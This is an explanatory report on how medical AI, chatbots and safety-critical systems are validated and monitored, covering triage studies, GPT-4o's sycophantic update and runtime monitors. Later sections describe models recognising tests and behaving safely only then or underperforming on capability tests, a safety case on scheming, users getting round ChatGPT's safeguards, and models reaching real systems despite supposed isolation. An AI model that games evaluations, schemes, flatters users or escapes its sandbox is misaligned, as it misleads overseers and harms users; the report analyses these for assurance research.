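OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested it on 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, each varied in 16 ways, such as changing the patient's race or adding a friend who played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency. In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone to an emergency department.

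That rate depends heavily on the choice of cases. The 64 answers covered only two emergencies, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The chatbot underestimated the asthma in 28 of 32 answers and the ketoacidosis in five of 32. In a supplementary test on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, it made no such mistake in 128 answers. Combining the two tests gives a much lower rate:

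33 / (64 + 128) ≈ 17%

Neither set of cases matches the mix of emergencies that people bring to the chatbot, so neither figure is the error rate in actual use.

The researchers also found a dangerous fault that does not depend on the mix. A banner with a crisis helpline appeared in all 16 answers when a patient described thoughts of taking an overdose, but in none of 16 when the same message also included normal laboratory results. A developer who had tested only the message without laboratory results would have concluded that the safeguard worked.

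In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the test resembled an exam because the chatbot had to answer with a letter from A to D and could not ask questions. They gave five recent models an asthma case 25 times with lettered choices and 25 times letting them answer in their own words. GPT-5.2 correctly recommended emergency care in four of the lettered answers and all 25 of the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

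This is good evidence that the exam format can cause errors, but it doesn't always cause them. With Ramaswamy's original wording, which also made the models choose a lettered answer, GPT-5.2 was right in all 32 answers about the two emergencies, while Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only 16. Across all 17 of Fraile Navarro's cases, removing the exam format raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 70.1%. The team tested the underlying models rather than ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region.

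No patients took part in either study. Ramaswamy's team argue that real users would do worse, because people leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. Fraile Navarro's team reply that in a real conversation the model can ask about what is missing, so nobody can infer from a single message how real users would do. Bean's trial supports Ramaswamy's team for 2024 models. Settling the question for 2026 models would take another trial with people.

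### The Epic sepsis model

Medical AI had similar problems before chatbots. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from their record. Its assumed use was to warn staff about sepsis they had not yet noticed.

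Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert level tested, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis but raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

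Staff who have to check eight patients to find one case may start to ignore the alerts. Engineers could learn about this risk from staff before setting the requirements. The University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* recommends using interviews or simulation for this, though not as the only method. In its example of an automated infusion pump for intensive care, one resulting requirement is that the system avoids overloading staff with alerts.

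The model probably did poorly partly because it used doctors' own actions as warning signs. If a doctor ordered antibiotics, the patient's score could rise, but by then the doctor already suspected an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this on 77,582 hospital stays, also at Michigan. The AUC was 0.62 when they included all predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they left out predictions made after clinicians had recognised the problem. A model can therefore score well on old records partly by detecting that a doctor is already worried, which doesn't help the doctor.

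Epic released a revised model in 2022 that relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it, which reduces the distribution shift that occurs when a model trained at one hospital is used at another.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google developed a system to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. In tests on stored photographs, it was over 90% accurate, about as accurate as a specialist. In Thailand, nurses in local clinics took the photographs and sent them to specialists, and patients waited up to ten weeks for a result. The system was supposed to give the nurse a result within minutes.

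Google researchers observed the company's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy in use at 11 clinics (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*). The system rejected 21% of 1,838 images because their quality was too low. Many clinics had no room that nurses could darken for the photographs. Slow internet connections delayed uploads, and at one clinic a two-hour failure halved the number of patients screened that day.

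Rejecting a blurred photograph is a sensible safeguard, and the system was probably meeting its specification when it did so. But an accuracy measured on usable photographs leaves out the patients who get no answer. If the system rejects 21% of images and is right about 90% of the others, only 71% of images get a correct result:

0.79 × 0.90 ≈ 0.71

The rule for rejected images was also based on the assumption that a referral does little harm. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse thought the eye looked healthy. Some had to travel a long way and lose a day's work. Because of this, some nurses discouraged patients from taking part in Google's study.

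The researchers changed the procedure so that specialists could review the rejected images before anyone told the patient to travel. The system later did well in Thai clinics. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) followed more than 7,600 patients at nine sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the same photographs. Both raised about the same number of false alarms.

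### Intended use in medical device law

Medical device law calls the assumed use of a product its intended use. In the United States, this depends on what the manufacturer objectively intends, which the authorities can infer from labels, advertising and the device's design. Doctors may use an authorised device off-label, meaning for a purpose or a patient outside its intended use. Under a 2021 rule, the manufacturer's knowledge that doctors do this does not by itself give the device a new intended use.

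Off-label use is often medically appropriate, but the manufacturer's validation may provide no evidence about it. For example, if a company validated an eye-screening system only on adults, a doctor who uses it on a ten-year-old is relying on an untested assumption that children's retinas look enough like adults' for the system to work.

Until 2 February 2026, the quality rule of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required design validation to include testing "under actual or simulated use conditions". The agency then replaced most of the rule's text, including that phrase, with a reference to the international standard ISO 13485. The standard requires manufacturers to show that a representative product can meet the requirements for its "specified application or intended use". It also requires a clinical or performance evaluation where regulations call for one.

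The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar, so a manufacturer that stops testing with users because the phrase is gone would take a risk. The agency's separate guidance on human factors still recommends trials with at least 15 people from each group of users. That is enough to find common mistakes, but by the rule of three, a mistake that none of the 15 makes could still affect nearly 20% of users.

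European law goes further in requiring manufacturers to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use. By that standard, a manufacturer would have to consider blurred photographs taken in a bright room, even if the instructions specified a dark room.

A company can avoid much of this by saying that its product is not a medical device. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, millions of people use consumer chatbots for triage despite disclaimers that they are not for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI itself described ChatGPT Health as recommending how urgently people should see a clinician. Ramaswamy's team think such products may need a safety evaluation before sale, as medical devices do. This seems reasonable if the evaluation tests the products with members of the public. A chatbot could pass an evaluation based on full case descriptions, as Bean's models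 nearly did, and still leave its users no better off.

### A chatbot that interviews the patient

Doctors do not expect patients to know which symptoms matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the doctor reached the diagnosis that was later accepted from the referral letter and the patient's history alone. Most medical tests of language models begin after someone has taken the history and written up the case.

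In *SymptomAI*, Google researchers Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot in the Fitbit app. From June 2025 to April 2026, 13,917 people used it to discuss symptoms they were having. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. The first let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these followed the standard questions that medical students learn, and the other two chose their own questions.

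About 1,200 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, which the researchers compared with the chatbot's list. All four interviewing versions were significantly more accurate than the first version, by about 28% on average. The clinician's diagnosis was among the top five in 77.5% of cases for the two versions that used standard questions and 72.1% for the two that chose their own, a difference that could be due to chance.

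For 517 of the participants, other clinicians read the conversations and wrote their own lists. Another clinician, who did not know who wrote each list, judged the chatbot's lists more accurate. The clinicians who wrote lists could not ask their own questions, so this doesn't show that the chatbot would do better than a doctor in a consultation.

The system could find a plausible diagnosis from what ordinary people said about their own illnesses. Its developers validated it on real symptoms that people described in their own words, rather than on exam questions, and compared several ways of conducting the conversation. They also repeated the test on 1,509 people from a general survey panel, in case Fitbit users were unusual, and accuracy fell only from 77.7% to 72.6%.

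But fewer than one in ten participants reported a diagnosis, and people who see a clinician may have clearer or more serious symptoms than those who don't. The study also measured only the chatbot's list, not what people did after reading it. It therefore addresses the first of the two losses in Bean's trial, which occurs when the model lacks information, but not the larger one, which occurs when people don't use a correct suggestion.

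### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

A trained clinician might make better use of the advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide most of the care. The researchers randomly gave 52 officers an assistant based on GPT-4o, while 51 worked without it. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients with ordinary complaints, and research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later.

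The assistant's design avoided some of the assumptions that failed elsewhere. It read the officers' notes as they typed, so they did not have to write it a question. It marked its comments green, yellow or red by the seriousness of the concern. Its instructions followed Kenyan treatment guidelines, and the officers could ignore it.

Expert reviewers thought the officers with the assistant kept better notes and more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost four cents. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups.

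The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with unresolved symptoms or needing emergency care. This happened to 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the assistant lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the 95% interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so the result makes an effect that large unlikely but cannot rule out a smaller one.

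The officers often did not follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the assistant had raised a red alert and judged 92% of its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's decision justified in only 28% of the cases. Similarly, in an earlier study that Bean's team cite, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and worse than the AI alone.

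The trial did not find that the assistant harmed anyone. Six patients died and 27 went to hospital, and independent reviewers linked none of these events to the assistant. But the researchers excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment, and acknowledge the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

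## What can be shown about a general-purpose AI model whose uses are not fixed in advance?

The developer of a general-purpose AI model has no single assumed use to design for, whereas the heater's engineers could at least assume it would be used in a living room. OpenAI's GPT-4o advised members of the public in Bean's trial and clinical officers in Nairobi, and other people used it to write code or talk through a divorce.

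### Eight steps that start from a known use

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps. The table applies these steps to an autopilot and to a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies can build into their products.

| Step | For an autopilot | For a foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | The aircraft, the weather, the pilots, and the sensors and how often they fail | A clinic, a law office or a teenager's bedroom |
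| 2. Set the system requirements | Hold the altitude within a given range | Helpful answers, which differ from place to place |
| 3. Analyse the hazards | The nose pitches down without a command | Hazards depend on an environment that the developer does not know |
| 4. Set the safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | The developer has no definite hazards to derive them from |
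| 5. Validate the requirements | Check that they deal with every hazard, including any that the safeguards introduce | The developer has no definite use to check them against |
| 6. Write the specification | Describe how the autopilot does its job | Nobody knows in detail how the model produces an answer |
| 7. Implement and verify | Show that the software satisfies the safety requirements | The same lack of knowledge makes this difficult |
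| 8. Make the assurance case | Argue that the other steps justify putting the aircraft into service | The argument has all the gaps above |

Steps 6 and 7 are hard for any system that relies on machine learning. Steps 1 to 5 are an extra problem for foundation models, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies that build applications must do them instead. If Bloomfield and Rushby are right that aircraft accidents come from failures to validate requirements, steps 1 to 5 matter most. In their longer report, they add that a general-purpose tool faces more demands than any one application. It therefore needs more assurance, even though it is harder to assure.

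A developer that runs its own chatbot knows something about its users. But when another company builds the developer's model into a product, the developer may never learn what the product does.

### Assure each application separately

The FAA certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but it never certifies software on its own, because the hazards depend on what the software controls. Similarly, a company that uses a model to draft hospital discharge letters can carry out the first five steps, because it knows who reads the letters and that a wrong dose is a serious hazard. It can add a guard, a simpler program that compares every dose in a letter with the prescription record. Engineers can verify the guard without understanding the model.

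This is probably the best available answer when the application is narrow enough. But the company still depends on a component it did not build. If it trains the model further for its own purpose, it can unwittingly weaken the model's protections. The model may also change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year of the model's launch. A company whose model changed that often would need new evidence roughly every ten weeks.

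Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask which general claims about a model would be most useful to the companies that build on it. One might be that the developer has tested the model in conversations of up to 300 messages in six named languages, and will give six months' notice of any change. Such a claim would work like the contracts between the makers of a lift's parts.

A general chatbot has no separate application to assure. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI could write a separate assurance case for each kind of use, but people switch between uses within a conversation. For example, someone who asks for a grapefruit salad recipe may then ask whether the salad is safe to eat with their blood pressure tablets.

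### Test for the worst case

A developer who does not know how people will use a model can still ask what the most dangerous use would be. If the model cannot help experts make a biological weapon even when they try their hardest, no product built on it can either, so the developer doesn't need a list of products. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a convincing argument of this kind that a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. That argument is stronger than any calculation showing that an explosion is unlikely.

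Engineers cannot measure everything a model can do in the way they can measure the fissile material in a nuclear core. If testers fail to make a model do something, a more skilful person may still succeed. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation beforehand.

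An argument that a model cannot do something can also depend heavily on the environment. In a published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that an AI would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. It used tests to argue that the model lacked at least one of them.

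Six outside reviewers worked on this case for about a day a week over three months. Their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), praises the case's clarity but finds large gaps. The case covered "internal deployment" without specifying which teams would use the model, or whether all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would. The reviewers also had no description of the model's tools and safeguards, and no hazard analysis.

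DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. This case is enough to disprove the general claim about people. The reviewers' other main example, the trading firm Knight Capital's loss of over $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012, is weaker because it falls below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Whether Gemini could cause something like the CrowdStrike crash depends on its environment, specifically on what Google lets it change.

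Even perfect tests for the worst case would miss ordinary harms. A nuclear plant that can withstand the largest credible tsunami can also withstand smaller ones, but an AI model that cannot design a pathogen might still encourage someone to stop taking their medicine. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to study representative applications as well, because small risks can become intolerable when a model is used on a vast scale. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week and one conversation in a million led to serious harm, 500 people would be seriously harmed every week.

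### Prove safety against a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods, which they call guaranteed safe AI, that put Jackson's formula in a form a computer can check. Each method combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, so in Jackson's terms it is a requirement. The verifier proves that the system satisfies the safety specification if the world model is right, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

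A proof can cover every input that the model allows, rather than only the sample covered by tests. Proofs have worked well for some conventional software. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a programme document of May 2026, cites seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

The guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the verifier proves that the system is safe for n steps according to the model, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least:

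(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000, this gives about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. The engineers still have to justify their value for ε, because the verifier cannot establish it.

For a chatbot, the world model would have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that a rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed model, because the harm depends on many facts about the world. They also doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both understandable and highly accurate. Instead, they suggest listing a range of things people might do and proving that the system is safe for all of them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the paper's authors, explains that such a model can be true without being exact, for example by predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees.

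Choosing the range is the hard part. If a chatbot recommends two painkillers and the range includes people who take 20, the verifier will reject the advice. If the range includes only people who follow instructions, the advice may pass, but the proof rests on the same assumption as the heater's warning label. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could construct such a range for human psychology. Another called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible, and added that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

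Monitoring is useful even when a system has a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and monitoring can reveal that it is wrong. The system could then switch to a more cautious backup. But a monitor that has access only to the text of a conversation cannot check how many tablets someone takes.

The post's best reply is that every safety approach relies on assumptions about the world, and this one makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions help reviewers, but *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a planner may find no violations in its model and still be unsafe because the model omits the relevant event. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) considers verifiable world models promising but still hard to build.

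Bloomfield and Rushby object that guaranteed safe AI covers only three of the eight steps: describing the environment, setting safety requirements and verification. It leaves out hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case, or at best leaves them implicit. In their view, these are the most important steps and the most likely to fail. For example, a verifier might prove that a chatbot never recommends an overdose, but the proof would not reveal that its developers had overlooked flattery as a hazard.

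*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does not appear to answer this objection directly. Its definition does require the world model to include every effect relevant to the safety specification. But if the developers miss a hazard when they write that specification, the hazard's effects will not count as relevant.

Ammann, who directs the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), comes closer to an answer. She expects that as computers do more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. The programme aims to develop tools that help people find unusual cases and hidden assumptions. This goal reflects the importance of hazard analysis and requirements validation, but the tools are still a research goal and not yet evidence that people can do these steps well for a general-purpose model.

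The programme has also narrowed. It cancelled its machine-learning strand, moved £18 million into tools for modelling and verification, and chose cybersecurity as its first application. Ammann explains that AI has advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on verified controls has become less likely. ARIA (2025) adds that feedback comes much faster in information technology. For now the programme is concentrating on software, whose environment is much easier to describe than a chatbot user's life. These reasons for narrowing do not show that the original aim was impossible.

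### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it more sycophantic, or eager to please. The model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had made several changes to its training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

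OpenAI used several kinds of checks before the release:

| Check | What it showed | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on prepared questions | Results were generally good | OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy |
| A trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version | Whether the answers were good for them |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Nobody explicitly identified sycophancy |
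| Safety tests that could block a launch | The update passed | They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |

OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results than to the experts' doubts. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

This was partly a failure of verification. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the company could have tested for it. The user trial was a form of validation, since people used the model as they normally would. Its result was misleading because it measured whether people liked the responses, and people often like flattery. A trial with more users would only have measured that preference more precisely.

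The assumed use was also out of date. OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Flattery does little damage when someone shares a poem, but it is dangerous when they ask whether to leave their job tomorrow.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let problems with behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good, and to invite some users to try certain updates early. These changes should make the same mistake less likely, but they will help less with a problem that no test measures and no expert notices.

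### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The Patriot battery also became less reliable the longer it ran.

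Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened. If they work for 99.9% of messages and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 200 messages is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

OpenAI also says that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. A developer cannot detect this by testing single messages, however many it tests. People in distress may talk for longer than others, so the safeguards may be weakest for some of the people who need them most.

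OpenAI has since announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*). *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that the company now redirects some sensitive conversations to safer models and reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* acknowledges that a danger may become apparent only over a long conversation, or several.

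By 2026 OpenAI was also giving ChatGPT "safety summaries" of earlier context. It reported that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

The company ran these tests itself, and the percentages do not show how many unsafe responses remain. A 39% improvement could raise the share of safe responses from 50% to about 70%, or from 70% to about 97%. The lower accuracy score suggests that some summaries contained mistakes, which could affect later answers.

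### What studies of real usage add

A developer can study real conversations to estimate the model's operational profile, then reweight its test results to match. The developer can also write new tests that resemble what people type, including spelling mistakes and incomplete accounts. The study may reveal uses that nobody had listed, the kind of discovery OpenAI made about personal advice.

Even a large sample can miss rare uses. If the developer uses an AI model to sort the sample, the model's mistakes can also distort the results. Suppose 0.1% of conversations involve a crisis, and the sorting model finds 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The study would report:

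0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 1.1%

This is about 11 times the true share. To correct the figure, people would have to check samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations.

Even a perfectly sorted record contains only what passed between the user and the model. It may not show that the user is 14 or left out an important symptom, and it usually doesn't show what they did next. In Bean's trial, for example, the conversations alone would not have shown that most participants failed to name a relevant condition afterwards. To learn about outcomes, a developer has to contact users later or run a trial.

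Usage studies also describe only past use. The developer of a new model has records only from older models, and people may use the new one differently because it is better or friendlier. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations. The records may also exclude products that other companies have built on the model, whose users the developer often knows least about.

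### When a model recognises a test

A language model may be able to tell a test from real use, unlike a heater, which cannot detect whether an engineer or a child has knocked it over. Test questions are often unusually tidy, with invented company names and a convenient opportunity to misbehave. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system could subvert an evaluation by detecting features that appear only in the test environment. This can happen without any plan to deceive. If training rewards careful behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests, the model may learn to be careful only in those situations.

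Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves safely in all of them. In the other tests, and in real use, it behaves unsafely 5% of the time. The developer would measure a failure rate of:

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5% = 1%

The true rate in use is five times as high, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal this. The developer could make the tests harder to recognise, for example by replaying the openings of real conversations. If the failure rate rises as the tests become more realistic, the original estimate was too low. If it stays the same, this is some reassurance, but the model may still be recognising the tests from a clue that the testers have not noticed.

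Testers can also be wrong about whether a model is acting on real systems. In several evaluations in 2026, developers believed their models were isolated, but the models reached real organisations' systems.

A model that recognises a worst-case test could also do worse in it than it would in use. A developer might then conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability when it has only failed to show it. DeepMind tried to deal with this kind of problem in its safety case by testing situational awareness itself. But the outside reviewers point out that situational awareness also makes a product more useful, so developers are working to increase it. A reassuring result for one model may therefore not apply to the next. The reviewers want the safety case to explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

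## How can a wrong assumption be found and corrected after release?

Once developers have stated what would make their safety case invalid, they can look for it while the system is in use. A machine can check some assumptions about its surroundings many times a second. Assumptions about people's habits usually take longer to check, because somebody has to collect and study records over weeks or months.

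### A robot that checks its own assumption

Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, give an early example of the automatic kind. In their simulation, a delivery robot drives towards a moving obstacle. Its designers assumed that obstacles move at no more than 0.2 metres a second. On that assumption, they used a model checker to verify that the robot never hits anything while it is moving. They then added a monitor, which works like this:

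1. The designers state the assumption as a limit that sensors can measure, here 0.2 metres a second.
2. The robot measures the speed of the obstacle ahead.
3. The monitor compares this speed with the limit.
4. If the obstacle is too fast, the robot brakes to a stop.

The robot normally starts to brake at a distance that allows for its own movement, the obstacle's movement and a small buffer. Suppose it drives at 0.5 metres a second, allows two seconds to stop and keeps a buffer of 0.1 metres:

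0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 = 1.5 metres

If the obstacle actually moves at 0.3 metres a second, the robot needs 1.7 metres. A monitor that detected the higher speed at 1.5 metres would correctly identify the wrong assumption, but too late to keep the full margin.

The simulations showed the same problem. The robot reacted to a false assumption only within a set radius. It collided when this radius was too small, and even with a large radius if the obstacle was fast enough. A suitable radius reduced collisions but did not eliminate them. These were simple tests, with one moving obstacle and a robot that could not change lanes.

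### When stopping is not safe

Aniculaesei and colleagues counted the robot as safe once it had stopped, even if something then ran into it. This assumption is reasonable for a slow robot in a corridor but not for a car on a motorway. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research showing that the timing of an emergency manoeuvre and how the car stops affect how safe the outcome is.

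A manoeuvre that is meant to be safe also relies on assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby recount a 2023 accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under a driverless car operated by the company Cruise, which then dragged her for several yards. According to Cruise's recall filing, the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over. Pulling over makes sense after a side impact, but not when a person is under the car.

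*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) points out that a monitor can detect a problem but does not determine the response. If a car's brakes weaken, for example, the car could brake earlier, keep to less hazardous roads or stop altogether. Engineers have to choose the response in advance and verify it separately.

### Which assumptions can a machine measure?

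Engineers can often replace a vague condition with a numerical limit. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* expresses limits in units such as centimetres of rain an hour or metres of visibility in fog, and a program can adjust them using simulated drives. Somebody still has to review the resulting rules, because they can conflict. In the paper's example, one rule puts a car driving at 60 kilometres an hour outside its operational design domain, while another puts the same car inside it if there is little rain.

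Other assumptions are hard to check with a sensor. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that engineers cannot directly monitor every property they have verified. A car can measure visibility but not whether the driver behind is about to look at a phone.

A monitor can compare the world with the engineers' description of safe conditions, but Leahy and colleagues note that this description may itself be wrong. If the engineers left flood water out of the description, a car in a flood could pass every check.

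### Does the old guarantee apply in a new place?

Before using a verified system somewhere new, a company could test whether its model of the surroundings still fits. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They tried it on a simulated vehicle that uses noisy estimates of a target's position and has to reach the target without hitting a barrier.

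The researchers collected data in the original setting and calculated a range for the probability of each size of error in the estimates. A model checker found that the lowest chance of success these ranges allowed was 58%. The researchers then collected data in a new setting and calculated the probability that the new error rates lay within the original ranges. Together, these steps give a two-part guarantee, such as 70% confidence that the vehicle succeeds at least 58% of the time.

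In four new sets of data from the unchanged setting, the vehicle always succeeded and the confidence was between 65% and 78%. The researchers also created ten settings in which the estimates were consistently off to one side. In those settings, the vehicle succeeded in only 2.5% to 50.5% of runs, and the confidence rounded to zero at four decimal places.

This is a clear separation, but the changes were large. The researchers left out smaller shifts, which a company would find hardest to notice, because they could not conclusively label them as inside or outside the model. The reported confidence is also the median over all the vehicle's possible positions, so it could stay high even if the model was badly wrong in nearly half of them. The method needs data from the new setting (1,000 runs in each case here), so it suits a trial before a wider release better than a car already in traffic.

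### False alarms and missed breaches

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured how often monitors make mistakes, using software that finds the runway in simulated images from a landing aircraft. Before training the software, they had to remove 36% of the ready-made training images because these lay outside the stated landing approach.

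They added three monitors. The position monitor checks whether the aircraft is within that approach. The appearance monitor checks whether brightness and similar properties of the image are within the range seen in training. The network monitor checks whether the neural network's internal signals resemble those seen when it answers correctly.

| Per 1,000 images | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
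|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| Position monitor | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Appearance monitor | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Network monitor | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

The three monitors together catch nearly half of the errors, but this is less impressive than it sounds. They reject 408 images in every 1,000, and rejecting 408 at random would catch about 82 errors. Of the 592 images they accept, 105 are still wrong:

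105 / 592 ≈ 17.7%

Without monitors, the error rate was 20.2%. The network monitor did best on its own, since 38% of the images it rejected were errors. On strongly blurred images, the appearance monitor caught every error only because it rejected every image. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their approach and consider this many rejections unacceptable for a safety-critical system.

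How sensitive a monitor should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that breaking off a landing unnecessarily does one unit of harm, and that landing with a wrong estimate of the runway's position does 50. If p is the probability that the estimate is wrong, the expected harm is 50p from landing and 1 − p from breaking off. These are equal when:

p = 1/51 ≈ 2%

The crew should therefore break off whenever p is above 2%, even though many of these break-offs will prove unnecessary. But the calculation assumes that crews will not start ignoring the monitor after frequent false alarms.

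Computing power is a smaller obstacle. *SENTIL* (2026) describes a test in which a small, cheap computer checked a car's behaviour against 60 rules, 85 times a second, during two hours of real driving. The computer kept up throughout and flagged 23 times the car broke or nearly broke a rule. At that rate, 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would produce 115,000 reports a day, and someone would have to decide which ones matter.

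### Safety performance indicators

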